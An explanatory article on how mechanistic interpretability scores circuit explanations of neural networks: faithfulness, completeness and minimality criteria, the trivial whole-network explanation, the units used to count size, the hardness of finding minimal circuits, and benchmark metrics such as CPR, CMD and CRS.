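# Trading size against coverage when judging explanations of neural networks

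## Why the whole network always passes as an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network's internals produce its outputs. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers that make up a language model, so researchers don't start with a description of the procedures those numbers carry out. They usually pick one behavior, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and search for the part of the network that produces it. That part, along with whatever they can say about what each piece does, serves as the explanation. A small part may reproduce one behavior and little else, while a larger part may reproduce several. The whole network reproduces everything the network does, and it ranks first under the most obvious ways of scoring explanations, even though offering it as an explanation explains nothing.

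### Circuits and ablation

To mark off parts of a network, researchers draw it as a computation graph, in which the nodes are components and each edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the usual components are attention heads, which move information from one word of the text to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each word separately. Every component adds its output to a running sum that all later components read, so there is an edge from each component to nearly every later one, and edges far outnumber components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of edges at 32,000 for GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Drawing the same model neuron by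 neuron gives even more edges.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that someone offers as the explanation of a behavior. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still defines it this way, but also allows nodes that stand for features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept).

The best-known circuit performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a group called Name Mover Heads copies the remaining name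 to the output.

To see what a circuit does by itself, researchers must ablate the rest of the network, which means replacing each other component's activation (its output on the current input) with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on a normal average level of input, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. Such an average keeps the information that a name is in a given position but removes which name it is. Another option is to use the component's activation on a single contrasting input, such as a sentence with a different correct answer.

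### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, reproduces what the full network does. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, N is the full network, ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated, and m is the measure of the behavior. For the Mary-and-John task, m is the logit difference, which is the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John", averaged over many prompts. A circuit gets f = 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated network and f = 1 if it matches the full network.

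Wang and colleagues reported the raw gap between their circuit and the full model. The model had a logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, at 3.10, or 87% of the model's. If the empty circuit has a logit difference of about zero, as expected once the information about the names is gone, f is also about 0.87.

f need not climb steadily toward 1 as a circuit grows, because some components work against the behavior. GPT-2 small has Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong. Suppose a circuit without them reached a logit difference of 4.2 (an invented figure). Its f would be 1.18, and adding the missing heads would bring f back down. Whether 1.18 is a good score depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues point out that some researchers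 want the components that help performance, while others want every component with a strong effect, including the harmful ones. For the second purpose, a score above 1 is an error, just as a score below 1 is.

### Three criteria from 2022

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria, including faithfulness, and later work has built on them. For example, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turned a related set into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. F(C) denotes the average logit difference of circuit C, and M denotes the full model.

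- Faithfulness: the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small. Circuit and model should stay alike when both suffer the same damage.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit there is some set K of other components such that, once K is gone, removing v as well changes F by a large amount.

Completeness matters because networks can be redundant. A model might run two identical circuits side by side and give the right answer if either one works. Either circuit would be perfectly faithful by itself, but an explanation that included only one would leave out half of the mechanism. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these other heads,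 which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, to the circuit.

That addition shows how the criteria conflict, since completeness favors including spare parts that do little in normal operation and minimality favors leaving them out. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of about half the size, with neither the backup heads nor the negative ones. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their full circuit, so the naive circuit is better on faithfulness alone. It did clearly worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found large mismatches for both circuits, and the worst for the larger one was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

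Minimality was easier to satisfy. All 26 heads in the circuit passed, with a threshold of 1% of the original logit difference. The set K can also differ from head to head, so a head counts as needed if it matters when at least one choice of K is knocked out.

### The explanation that cannot fail

If the circuit is the whole network, the numerator and denominator of f are the same expression, so f = 1. This holds for every behavior, every choice of m and every method of ablation, provided that ablating everything changes m. The whole network also passes completeness, because the circuit and the network remain identical when the same components are ablated from both. It has perfect necessity (how much of a behavior disappears when one ablates the circuit and leaves the rest intact) too, because ablating the circuit ablates every component.

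Coverage is the number of behaviors on which an explanation reaches a stated level of faithfulness. Judging explanations by coverage makes the problem worse. Combining the circuits for two behaviors will usually cover both, although an added component may sometimes suppress a behavior that was covered before. Someone who keeps adding components to increase coverage will eventually reach the entire network, even if coverage drops at some steps.

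Only the minimality criterion can rule out the whole network as an explanation. It probably would on the Mary-and-John task, since many of the 144 heads plausibly do nothing for that task, however the network is damaged. But the criterion becomes less likely to rule out the whole network as the list of behaviors grows, because a component that does nothing for one behavior may be needed for another. Few components are likely to do nothing across everything a model learned to do, so the whole network might then count as minimal too.

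In ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, selection depends on a threshold τ that the person running the search has to choose. ACDC starts from the full graph, works backward from the output, and deletes an edge whenever the deletion moves the circuit's predictions away from the network's by less than τ. With τ above zero, it can be very selective. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. With τ at zero, it would delete nothing and return the whole network, because the full graph's predictions already match the network's and no deletion can bring them closer.

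More elaborate tests have the same gap. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method for testing a hypothesis about what each part of a network computes. The hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For instance, if a head only registers whether a sentence begins with an open parenthesis, its activation on one such sentence should work as well as its activation on another. The method makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits and measures how much of the network's performance remains. A hypothesis that permits no swaps leaves performance unchanged, so it passes. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), who compare several such methods, show that causal scrubbing always accepts an "explanation" with one node for every node of the network, each of which merely stores all the information it receives.

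In Redwood Research's own experiments on a small transformer that judges whether parentheses balance, the more specific hypothesis scored lower, as one would expect. Two partial hypotheses recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, while a hypothesis that combined all their claims recovered 72%. Redwood Research reasonably took the drop as a sign that the claims were subtly wrong, but a reader who ranked the three by score alone would prefer the vaguer ones.

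A stricter test may expose mechanisms that a circuit left out, but it does not solve the problem. As Jenner and his co-authors note, an explanation may have to include more of the network to pass. Stricter tests therefore favor the trivial explanation, which is the whole network. The score has to account for size separately, and Mueller and colleagues do this by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes and taking areas under the resulting curve.

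### Three candidates

In an invented example of the trade-off, a network has 1,024 edges, and researchers test explanations of it on 10 behaviors with 100 prompts each. They measure misfit as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, between the network's predictions and the circuit's. At a misfit of 1 nat, the circuit gives the words the network would predict about 2.7 times less probability than the network does, on a geometric average. At 0.05 nats, it gives them about 5% less. Misfit is stricter than f here because errors on different prompts cannot cancel, so misfit is zero only if the circuit's predictions match the network's on every prompt.

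Candidates A and B have a misfit of 0.05 nats per prompt on behaviors they cover and 1 nat on behaviors they don't. Candidate W is the network itself, so its misfit is zero everywhere.

| Candidate | Make-up | Edges | Behaviors covered | Total misfit over 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four circuits of 15 edges each, overlapping | 20 | 4 | 620 nats |
| B | Six circuits of 20 edges each, no edge in common | 120 | 6 | 430 nats |
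| W | The whole network | 1,024 | 10 | 0 nats |

The four circuits in A would need 60 edges if they were separate. They fit into 20 because each edge belongs to three of them on average. This sharing may be a sign that A captures something general, while B is closer to a list. Coverage and misfit don't measure this difference, and both rank W first, B second and A third.

Dividing coverage by size stops the whole network from winning, but it can make an explanation that is far too small win instead. A scores 4/20 = 0.2 behaviors per edge, B scores 6/120 = 0.05, and W scores about 0.01, so the order is reversed and the whole network comes last. A single edge could be enough to cover one behavior, such as a direct connection from the current word to the output that puts "York" after "New". That edge would score 1, five times as much as A, although it would leave nine behaviors unexplained and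 905 nats of misfit.

The ratio is also an odd guide to whether an explanation should be extended. If six more edges would let A cover a fifth behavior, its score would fall from 0.2 to 5/26, or about 0.19. B could add up to 19 edges to cover one more behavior and still improve its score. The single edge could not improve its score by adding behaviors one at a time, even if each needed only one more edge. The lower an explanation's score, the more edges it can add for a new behavior and still improve, whereas an information criterion applies the same penalty for each added parameter.

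## Choosing what to count as size

Dividing coverage by the number of edges, or applying a penalty for each edge, assumes that edges are the right measure of size. Researchers also count components, neurons, learned features and parameters, and the choice can change which of two explanations counts as smaller.

This can happen in the invented example. Suppose 64 components send out the network's 1,024 edges, 16 each on average. A's 20 edges start at 16 different components. B's 120 edges start at only 12, because its six circuits run through the same components even though they have no edges in common. A is a sixth of B's size when we count edges, but B is smaller when we count components. Since B also covers more behaviors, counting components removes the trade-off between size and coverage. It also makes B look less like a list, because the circuits share components but not edges.

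### What each unit favors

Counting components, or nodes, favors explanations that attribute a behavior to a few components, however many connections those components have. For example, Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task, but that count doesn't measure how the heads are connected.

Counting edges favors circuits with few connections, but such a circuit can still involve most of the network's components. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared several search methods on GPT-2. On the Mary-and-John task, an edge-based method removed 43% of the attention heads but no MLP neurons. Their own method removes nodes of several sizes at once, from whole blocks down to single neurons. It cut half of the MLP layers and well over half of the MLP neurons with about the same accuracy (95.8% against 95.2%),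 but the divergence from the full network's predictions rose from 0.17 to 0.47.

The count also has to match the test. When a search returns a list of edges, a strict test keeps only those edges, while a loose test keeps every outgoing edge of any component where a listed edge starts. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that the loose test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Anyone who counts only the listed edges but runs the loose test is reporting the accuracy of a much larger circuit than the one they counted.

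Neurons are a finer unit, but researchers use the word in two ways. An MLP layer expands its input into a long list of activations, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result into an output vector. Some researchers call each activation a neuron. Others, including Mueller and colleagues, use the word for a single dimension of any vector, such as the MLP's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output dimensions. They hypothesize that single activations are natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, whereas nothing singles out the individual dimensions of the output. With a better way to rank neurons, about 200 activations were enough for near-perfect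 faithfulness. That figure counts the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two nodes, so it isn't comparable with a count that ignores position.

Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that approximates an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Counting features favors explanations whose concepts happen to be in the dictionary. The part of the vector that the approximation misses is called the error term. In the comparison by Arora and colleagues, a circuit could include the error term as a single node, although it may contain anything the features missed. Even with this allowance, circuits made of features were no sparser than circuits made of neurons.

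Parameters are the smallest of the common units, and a low parameter count can be misleading about how many larger units remain. Haider and colleagues point out that a neuron stays active until all of its incoming weights are gone. Each MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 incoming weights, so deleting 767 of them from every neuron would remove 99.9% of those weights but no neurons.

### Converting units into weighted edges

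To compare circuits of different kinds, Mueller and colleagues convert everything into edges. Including a whole node counts as including all its outgoing edges. Including one of the d neurons in a node counts as including 1/d of each of the node's edges in the circuit. The weighted edge count is

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|, summed over all edges (u, v) in C,

where N_u is the set of neurons in node u and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. They then divide by the number of possible edges.

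A circuit might have one attention head and one MLP layer, each writing a 768-dimensional vector. If it includes all 768 dimensions of the head and 4 of its edges, those edges count as 4 × 768/768 = 4. If it also includes 192 dimensions of the MLP layer and 10 of its edges, those count as 10 × 192/768 = 2.5. The total is 6.5, or 0.6% of a network with 1,024 edges. If the circuit instead included the whole MLP layer as a node with 16 outgoing edges, the total would be 4 + 16 = 20.

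This conversion puts methods that select whole nodes at a disadvantage. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, an edge-based method scored 0.03 and its node-based counterpart 0.27, on a measure that summarizes results over many circuit sizes. On this measure, 0 is best and random circuits score 0.75. Mueller and colleagues think the gap is probably because each node counts as many edges. At least part of the gap therefore comes from how size is counted rather than from how well each method finds what matters.

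Counting an edge as smaller when it includes only some neurons is also debatable. An edge that carries 192 of 768 dimensions counts as a quarter of an edge, but its description must specify which 192, so it is longer than a description of the whole edge. A measure in bits would include that extra length.

### How the grain changes the verdict

Drawing a network in finer detail does not always reveal more parts to cut. Niels and Iván give an example in a post on the forum LessWrong that examines the 2022 criteria of Wang and colleagues. Their toy model outputs the sum of its three nodes. Node A does the task perfectly by itself. The other two nodes always output −1 and +1, so they cancel. Ablation sets a node to zero, and performance is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong.

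With all three nodes, performance is 1. Removing −1 leaves A + 1, which is wrong, so performance falls to 0. Removing +1 or A also reduces it to 0. Every node therefore passes the minimality test, and the full model counts as minimal, although A alone also has a performance of 1.

If we draw the same model more coarsely, merging −1 and +1 into one node O that always outputs zero, then removing O changes nothing, whether or not A is present. The full model is therefore minimal in the fine drawing but not in the coarse one, although the computation is the same. The criterion also accepts the circuit made of A and −1, which fails at the task, because removing −1 changes performance a lot, even though the change is an improvement.

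Drawing the model in finer detail can also make redundant parts easier to detect, as one would expect. Niels and Iván add a node Σ that sums −1 and +1 before the output. Removing Σ alone removes both constants and leaves performance at 1, so a test that removes one node at a time from the full model now detects something to cut. The 2022 criterion still doesn't, because once −1 is gone, removing Σ raises performance from 0 to 1, which counts as a large change.

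In real networks, circuits can also be described in finer detail than their edges. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes circuits by their nodes, by their edges, or by edges together with the channel each edge uses inside the model. Two circuits with identical edges can use different channels.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

The toy model fails because two parts can be removed only together. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four notions of minimality that treat such cases differently. All four start from a yes-or-no test of whether a circuit is faithful, and the researcher can choose any such test.

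Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six nodes and outputs the XOR of the nodes' values, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Node v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁, v₄ and v₅ both equal x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. Equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ on every input.

| Notion | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
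|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | v₁ |

In the three-node circuit, removing v₂ leaves x₂ XOR x₁, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. Removing v₃ has the same effect, and removing v₁ leaves a constant 0. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is correct. In the circuit of v₂ and v₄, no node or group of nodes can be removed, yet the circuit is still twice as large as it needs to be because the smallest circuit uses a different node.

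"Minimal" in a paper could mean any of these. The 2022 criterion is looser than local minimality because a component can meet it even if it matters only after others are removed.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Researchers seldom know whether a circuit is the smallest one, and mathematical results suggest that they often can't. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks built only of layers of neurons, and measured size in neurons. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on one input. Unless P = NP, which few experts expect, no algorithm can do this for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. If the circuit must agree with the network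 on all possible inputs, the problem is in a class that is probably harder still. Requiring wide coverage therefore makes small explanations harder to find as well as rarer.

Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out efficient approximation methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or within any chosen percentage of its size. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input, however, takes only polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues argue that search methods like ACDC are suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why published circuits often contain parts that do nothing.

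These are worst-case results. A trained network might have structure that makes the search easier, and general-purpose solvers can handle many NP-complete problems in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that such structure is possible but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

Hadad and colleagues work out how many faithfulness tests each notion requires. For a graph with 1,024 edges, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit after about 10 tests. Trying to remove each edge once takes 1,024 tests. Repeating these passes until no single edge can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit and may take on the order of a million tests.

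One pass produces a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary tests on language models don't have this property, as the Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small show. Hadad and colleagues proved that certain stricter tests do. These tests require the circuit to stay close to the network for every input in a continuous region, and for every value that the ablated components could take over a region at least as large, including mixtures of values from different inputs.

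To find the smallest circuit, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose ablation leaves no faithful circuit in the rest of the network. Every faithful circuit must therefore contain at least one component from each blocking set. If the search has found all the blocking sets and the test is monotonic, the smallest collection of components that meets this condition is the smallest circuit. With only some blocking sets, the size of that collection is a lower bound on circuit size. In their experiments, some circuits from the one-pass search matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass the same test.

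The networks were small image classifiers. On handwritten digits, a search that tested faithfulness on sampled inputs took 0.3 seconds and found circuits of 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of them stayed faithful throughout a small region around the inputs. The search that proved faithfulness for the whole region took about ten minutes per circuit and found circuits of 15.8 neurons, all of which were faithful there by construction. The sampled circuits were therefore smaller partly because their test was easier. Nobody can yet run such proofs on large language models.

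The search for a circuit also adds noise to its size. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits found with rare words were systematically larger. Yet in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by the circuits for most word groups were enough for at least 99% of circuit performance, and the extra edges found with one group of words also helped on the others. The larger circuits were probably a by-product of the search, so a modest difference in size between two circuits is weak evidence that one mechanism is simpler than the other.

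### Size hidden in the translation

Many explanations go beyond a list of parts. They state an algorithm whose variables stand for concepts, together with a map that translates the network's internal states into values of those variables. The map may be as simple as "the variable is 1 when this neuron is active", or it may itself be a neural network. None of the units above includes the map, so an explanation with a tiny algorithm can count as small even if its map is very large.

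Researchers usually test such an explanation by swapping information between two inputs. For the Mary-and-John task, an algorithm might have one variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. The researcher uses the map to find this variable in the network's state, copies its value from the run on one sentence into the run on another, and checks whether the network now gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

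Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test means little if the map can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order.
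- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs that task. The assumptions are mild, and large networks roughly meet the ones about their internal states.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. With a powerful map, the one-variable algorithm reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised language models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. An untrained network has no method for telling Mary from John, so the method must have come from the map.

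The results during training are more encouraging. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect alignment at every step, including before any training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. The simplest map that works therefore provides information that accuracy alone doesn't.

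The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it may not be possible to learn that map from a reasonable amount of data. On a smaller task, an algorithm that just copies its first input into a variable stayed near 50% with every map that Sutter and colleagues tried. They suspect that the maps were too small, since the network seemed to contain the information.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy without an assumption about how networks encode information. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial alignments, but it would miss anything that a network encodes non-linearly. Small recurrent networks encode some things this way, but Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no causal variable encoded non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

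Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They say a network implements an algorithm whenever some map aligns the two, because such a map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every true statement of this kind is a good explanation. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do in unexamined cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, such as "both pairs match". If the child does this by comparing the two relations, the ability should extend to pairs of arrows. A map fitted to shapes and faces will predict this only if it matches how the child represents sameness.

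This reply replaces a fixed limit on complexity with a test, which seems right, but the test has to be demanding. The maps for untrained networks did well on held-out sentences of the same type, so only inputs of a new kind, such as a different sentence pattern, can show whether a map reflects something in the network itself. Geiger and colleagues don't say which maps are acceptable in general, and they expect the answer to differ between systems and tasks.

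A dictionary of learned features is also a translation map. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoders that have eight times as many features as the input vector has dimensions. For a vector of 4,096 dimensions, such an autoencoder has 32,768 features and about 268 million weights. A count of the features in a circuit leaves out these weights. The same dictionary serves every behavior, though, so its size counts less against an explanation with wide coverage than against one that covers a single task.

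### What to report

An explanation's size is interpretable only when given with its unit and level of detail. "Twenty edges" could mean edges between whole layers, between attention heads, or between neurons at particular positions in a sentence. The faithfulness test should keep exactly the parts that the count includes.

The total number of units matters as well. In one experiment with *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, two circuits for the Mary-and-John task each kept 70% of a language model's units. One kept 371 of 528 nodes, and the other kept 825,754 of 1,179,648 neurons. A reader needs both the percentage and the raw counts, because the circuits look equal in size by percentage but incomparable by count. They also weren't equally good, since the node circuit scored 0.35 for sufficiency when run alone and the neuron circuit scored 0.24.

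A full statement for candidate A might be that it has 20 of the network's 1,024 edges, its nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers at all positions, and the test kept only those 20 edges. If a learned map connects A to an algorithm, the statement should also include the type of map, its number of layers and parameters, its accuracy on a new kind of input, and the accuracy a map of the same type reaches on an untrained copy of the network.

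## Comparing explanations across a range of sizes

Once researchers have settled on a unit of size, they can compare explanations without deciding how heavily to penalize each extra edge. They can compare the sizes of equally faithful explanations, compare the faithfulness of explanations of the same size, or measure faithfulness at many sizes and score the whole curve.

### Matching on faithfulness or on size

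Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, compared the sizes of circuits that perform equally well. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, to test whether this gives them smaller circuits than ordinary dense models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar overall ability. The ratio was roughly the same at other target losses, so the result isn't specific to 0.15. However, the target loss measured how well a circuit did the task, not how closely it matched the full network.

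*MechRL* (2026) instead required f ≥ 0.9 and compared three search methods on ten behaviors. ACDC, the edge-deleting search of Conmy and colleagues, returned the smallest circuit on nine. If a method can't meet a fixed requirement at any size, as happened with ACDC at least once, it has no circuit size to compare.

Comparing explanations at a single size has a similar weakness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives its main results at 5% of edges. At that size, one circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 had a faithfulness of only 0.07. Readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the circuit needs slightly more edges or the search picked the wrong ones. The appendix helps answer this by plotting faithfulness at other sizes.

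Even when two circuits have the same size, the more faithful one may not be better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. In some pairs, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness, so a researcher who selected by faithfulness would have discarded the better one.

Results from very few prompts are especially unreliable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit of 10 edges may match the network's output on one prompt by coincidence. Adding edges can then increase the error on that prompt even though the circuit is getting closer to the network overall. The paper proposes a pessimistic version of the measure, in which adding edges never makes the score worse.

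### The Pareto frontier

An explanation is on the Pareto frontier if every smaller explanation is less faithful and every more faithful one is larger. Anyone who prefers smaller and more faithful explanations can discard those off the frontier without deciding how much size matters relative to faithfulness. In the invented example, a candidate with 150 edges and 500 nats of misfit would be off the frontier because B has fewer edges (120) and less misfit (430 nats).

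A, B and W are all on the frontier, since each step up in size reduces the misfit, so the frontier doesn't determine which is best. It also includes the single edge that puts "York" after "New", with a misfit of 905 nats, and the empty circuit, with 1,000. A matched comparison picks one point on the frontier, and the result depends on the coverage or size at which explanations are matched. If an explanation must cover at least four behaviors, A is the smallest that qualifies. If it must cover five or six, B is the smallest, and beyond six only W qualifies. A limit of 100 edges selects A, while a limit of 500 selects B.

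The same idea works with other pairs of quantities. *MechRL* plots the size of a circuit at f ≥ 0.9 against the number of times the search had to run the network. ACDC finds small circuits but needs many runs, while a greedy method based on gradients needs far fewer but finds circuits of less consistent size. These two methods form the frontier, and the paper's own method, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, falls behind it. Gao and colleagues plot circuit size against a model's overall loss. Zeroing more weights moved the model along the frontier, giving smaller circuits but a weaker model, while making the model larger improved the frontier itself.

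### Two areas under one curve

Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark, MIB, to compare search methods and not individual circuits. Most methods give every edge an importance score, so one run yields a whole family of circuits: the top 1% of edges, the top 2%, and so on. If C_k is the circuit that contains a share k of the network, by weighted edge count, the two scores for a family are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

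CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best. CPR suits researchers who want only the helpful components, so Mueller and colleagues build circuits for it by adding the edges with the highest scores first. For CMD, which suits researchers who want the harmful components too, they add the edges with the largest absolute scores first.

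In practice, they measure f at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the network. They join neighboring points with straight lines and compute the areas from these lines.

Suppose a method's circuits are useless (f = 0) up to 50% of the network, and f then rises in a straight line to 1 at 100%. The area under the curve is a triangle 0.5 wide and 1 high, so CPR is 0.25 and CMD is about 0.75. Random circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small got these same scores. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that a random ordering gets 0.25 only because the last circuit is the whole network. Every method's curve ends at that point, so including the whole network gives no method an advantage.

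A method whose circuits matched the network at every size would have a CMD of 0 and a CPR of 1. CPR can exceed 1 because f can.

### What the benchmark and the shared task found

Mueller and colleagues tested methods on four language models, using the Mary-and-John task, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Scoring an edge directly requires replacing its activation and running the network again, which takes one run per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A refinement, EAP-IG-inputs, averages the gradients at several points between the original input and a contrasting one. It did best on average on both CPR and CMD. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 for all four models on the Mary-and-John task, but 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B on the harder of two sets of school science questions.

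The exact method was less reliable than its approximation. It did very well on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. They also note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition run with a research workshop, used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for eight circuit-finding methods entered by three teams. Mondorf and colleagues' Hybrid-Ens, which averages the scores of four existing methods, had the strongest CPR results, though only on three combinations of model and task. Nikankin and colleagues removed edges whose estimated effect changed sign between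 resamples of the data, and reserved part of each circuit for helpful edges. Their entry was especially strong on CMD, except on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric.

The results for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small show how differently the two metrics separate the methods:

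| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| UGS, a learned mask over edges | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Nikankin and colleagues' entry | 1.89 | 0.02 |
| Exact effect of each edge | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid-Ens | 2.43 | 0.03 |

The serious methods have nearly the same CMD here, but their CPR ranges from 0.97 to 2.43. UGS learns which edges to keep by trying to preserve the network's predictions. If it succeeds, its CPR will be close to 1, so it looks worse than methods whose circuits score well above 1.

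Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a similar split. Their method, GIM, changes how gradients pass through the network to allow for components that compensate for each other. GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, but the two methods did about equally well on CMD. They suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR but not for CMD, because the circuits for CMD ignore the sign of an edge's score.

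### Small circuits and overshoot

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both areas for using a linear scale for size. Circuits with 1–2% of the components get the same weight as circuits with 50–51%, although nearly every method has recovered the behavior by 50%. The paper also criticizes CPR for rewarding overshoot. Arora and colleagues had made both criticisms a few weeks earlier, adding that a very high f at some sizes can hide a low f at others.

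As an alternative, Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose the circuit recognition score (CRS). For a curve h measured at sizes ℓ₁ < … < ℓ_J, it is

CRS(h) = Σ w_j · min{1, h(ℓ_j)} / Σ w_j

The weight w_j is the local spacing of the sizes on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of size counts about equally. Capping h at 1 means that overshoot earns neither credit nor penalty. At MIB's ten sizes, the weights work out as follows:

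| Circuit sizes | Weight in CPR and CMD | Weight in CRS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% (four sizes) | 1.4% | 39% |
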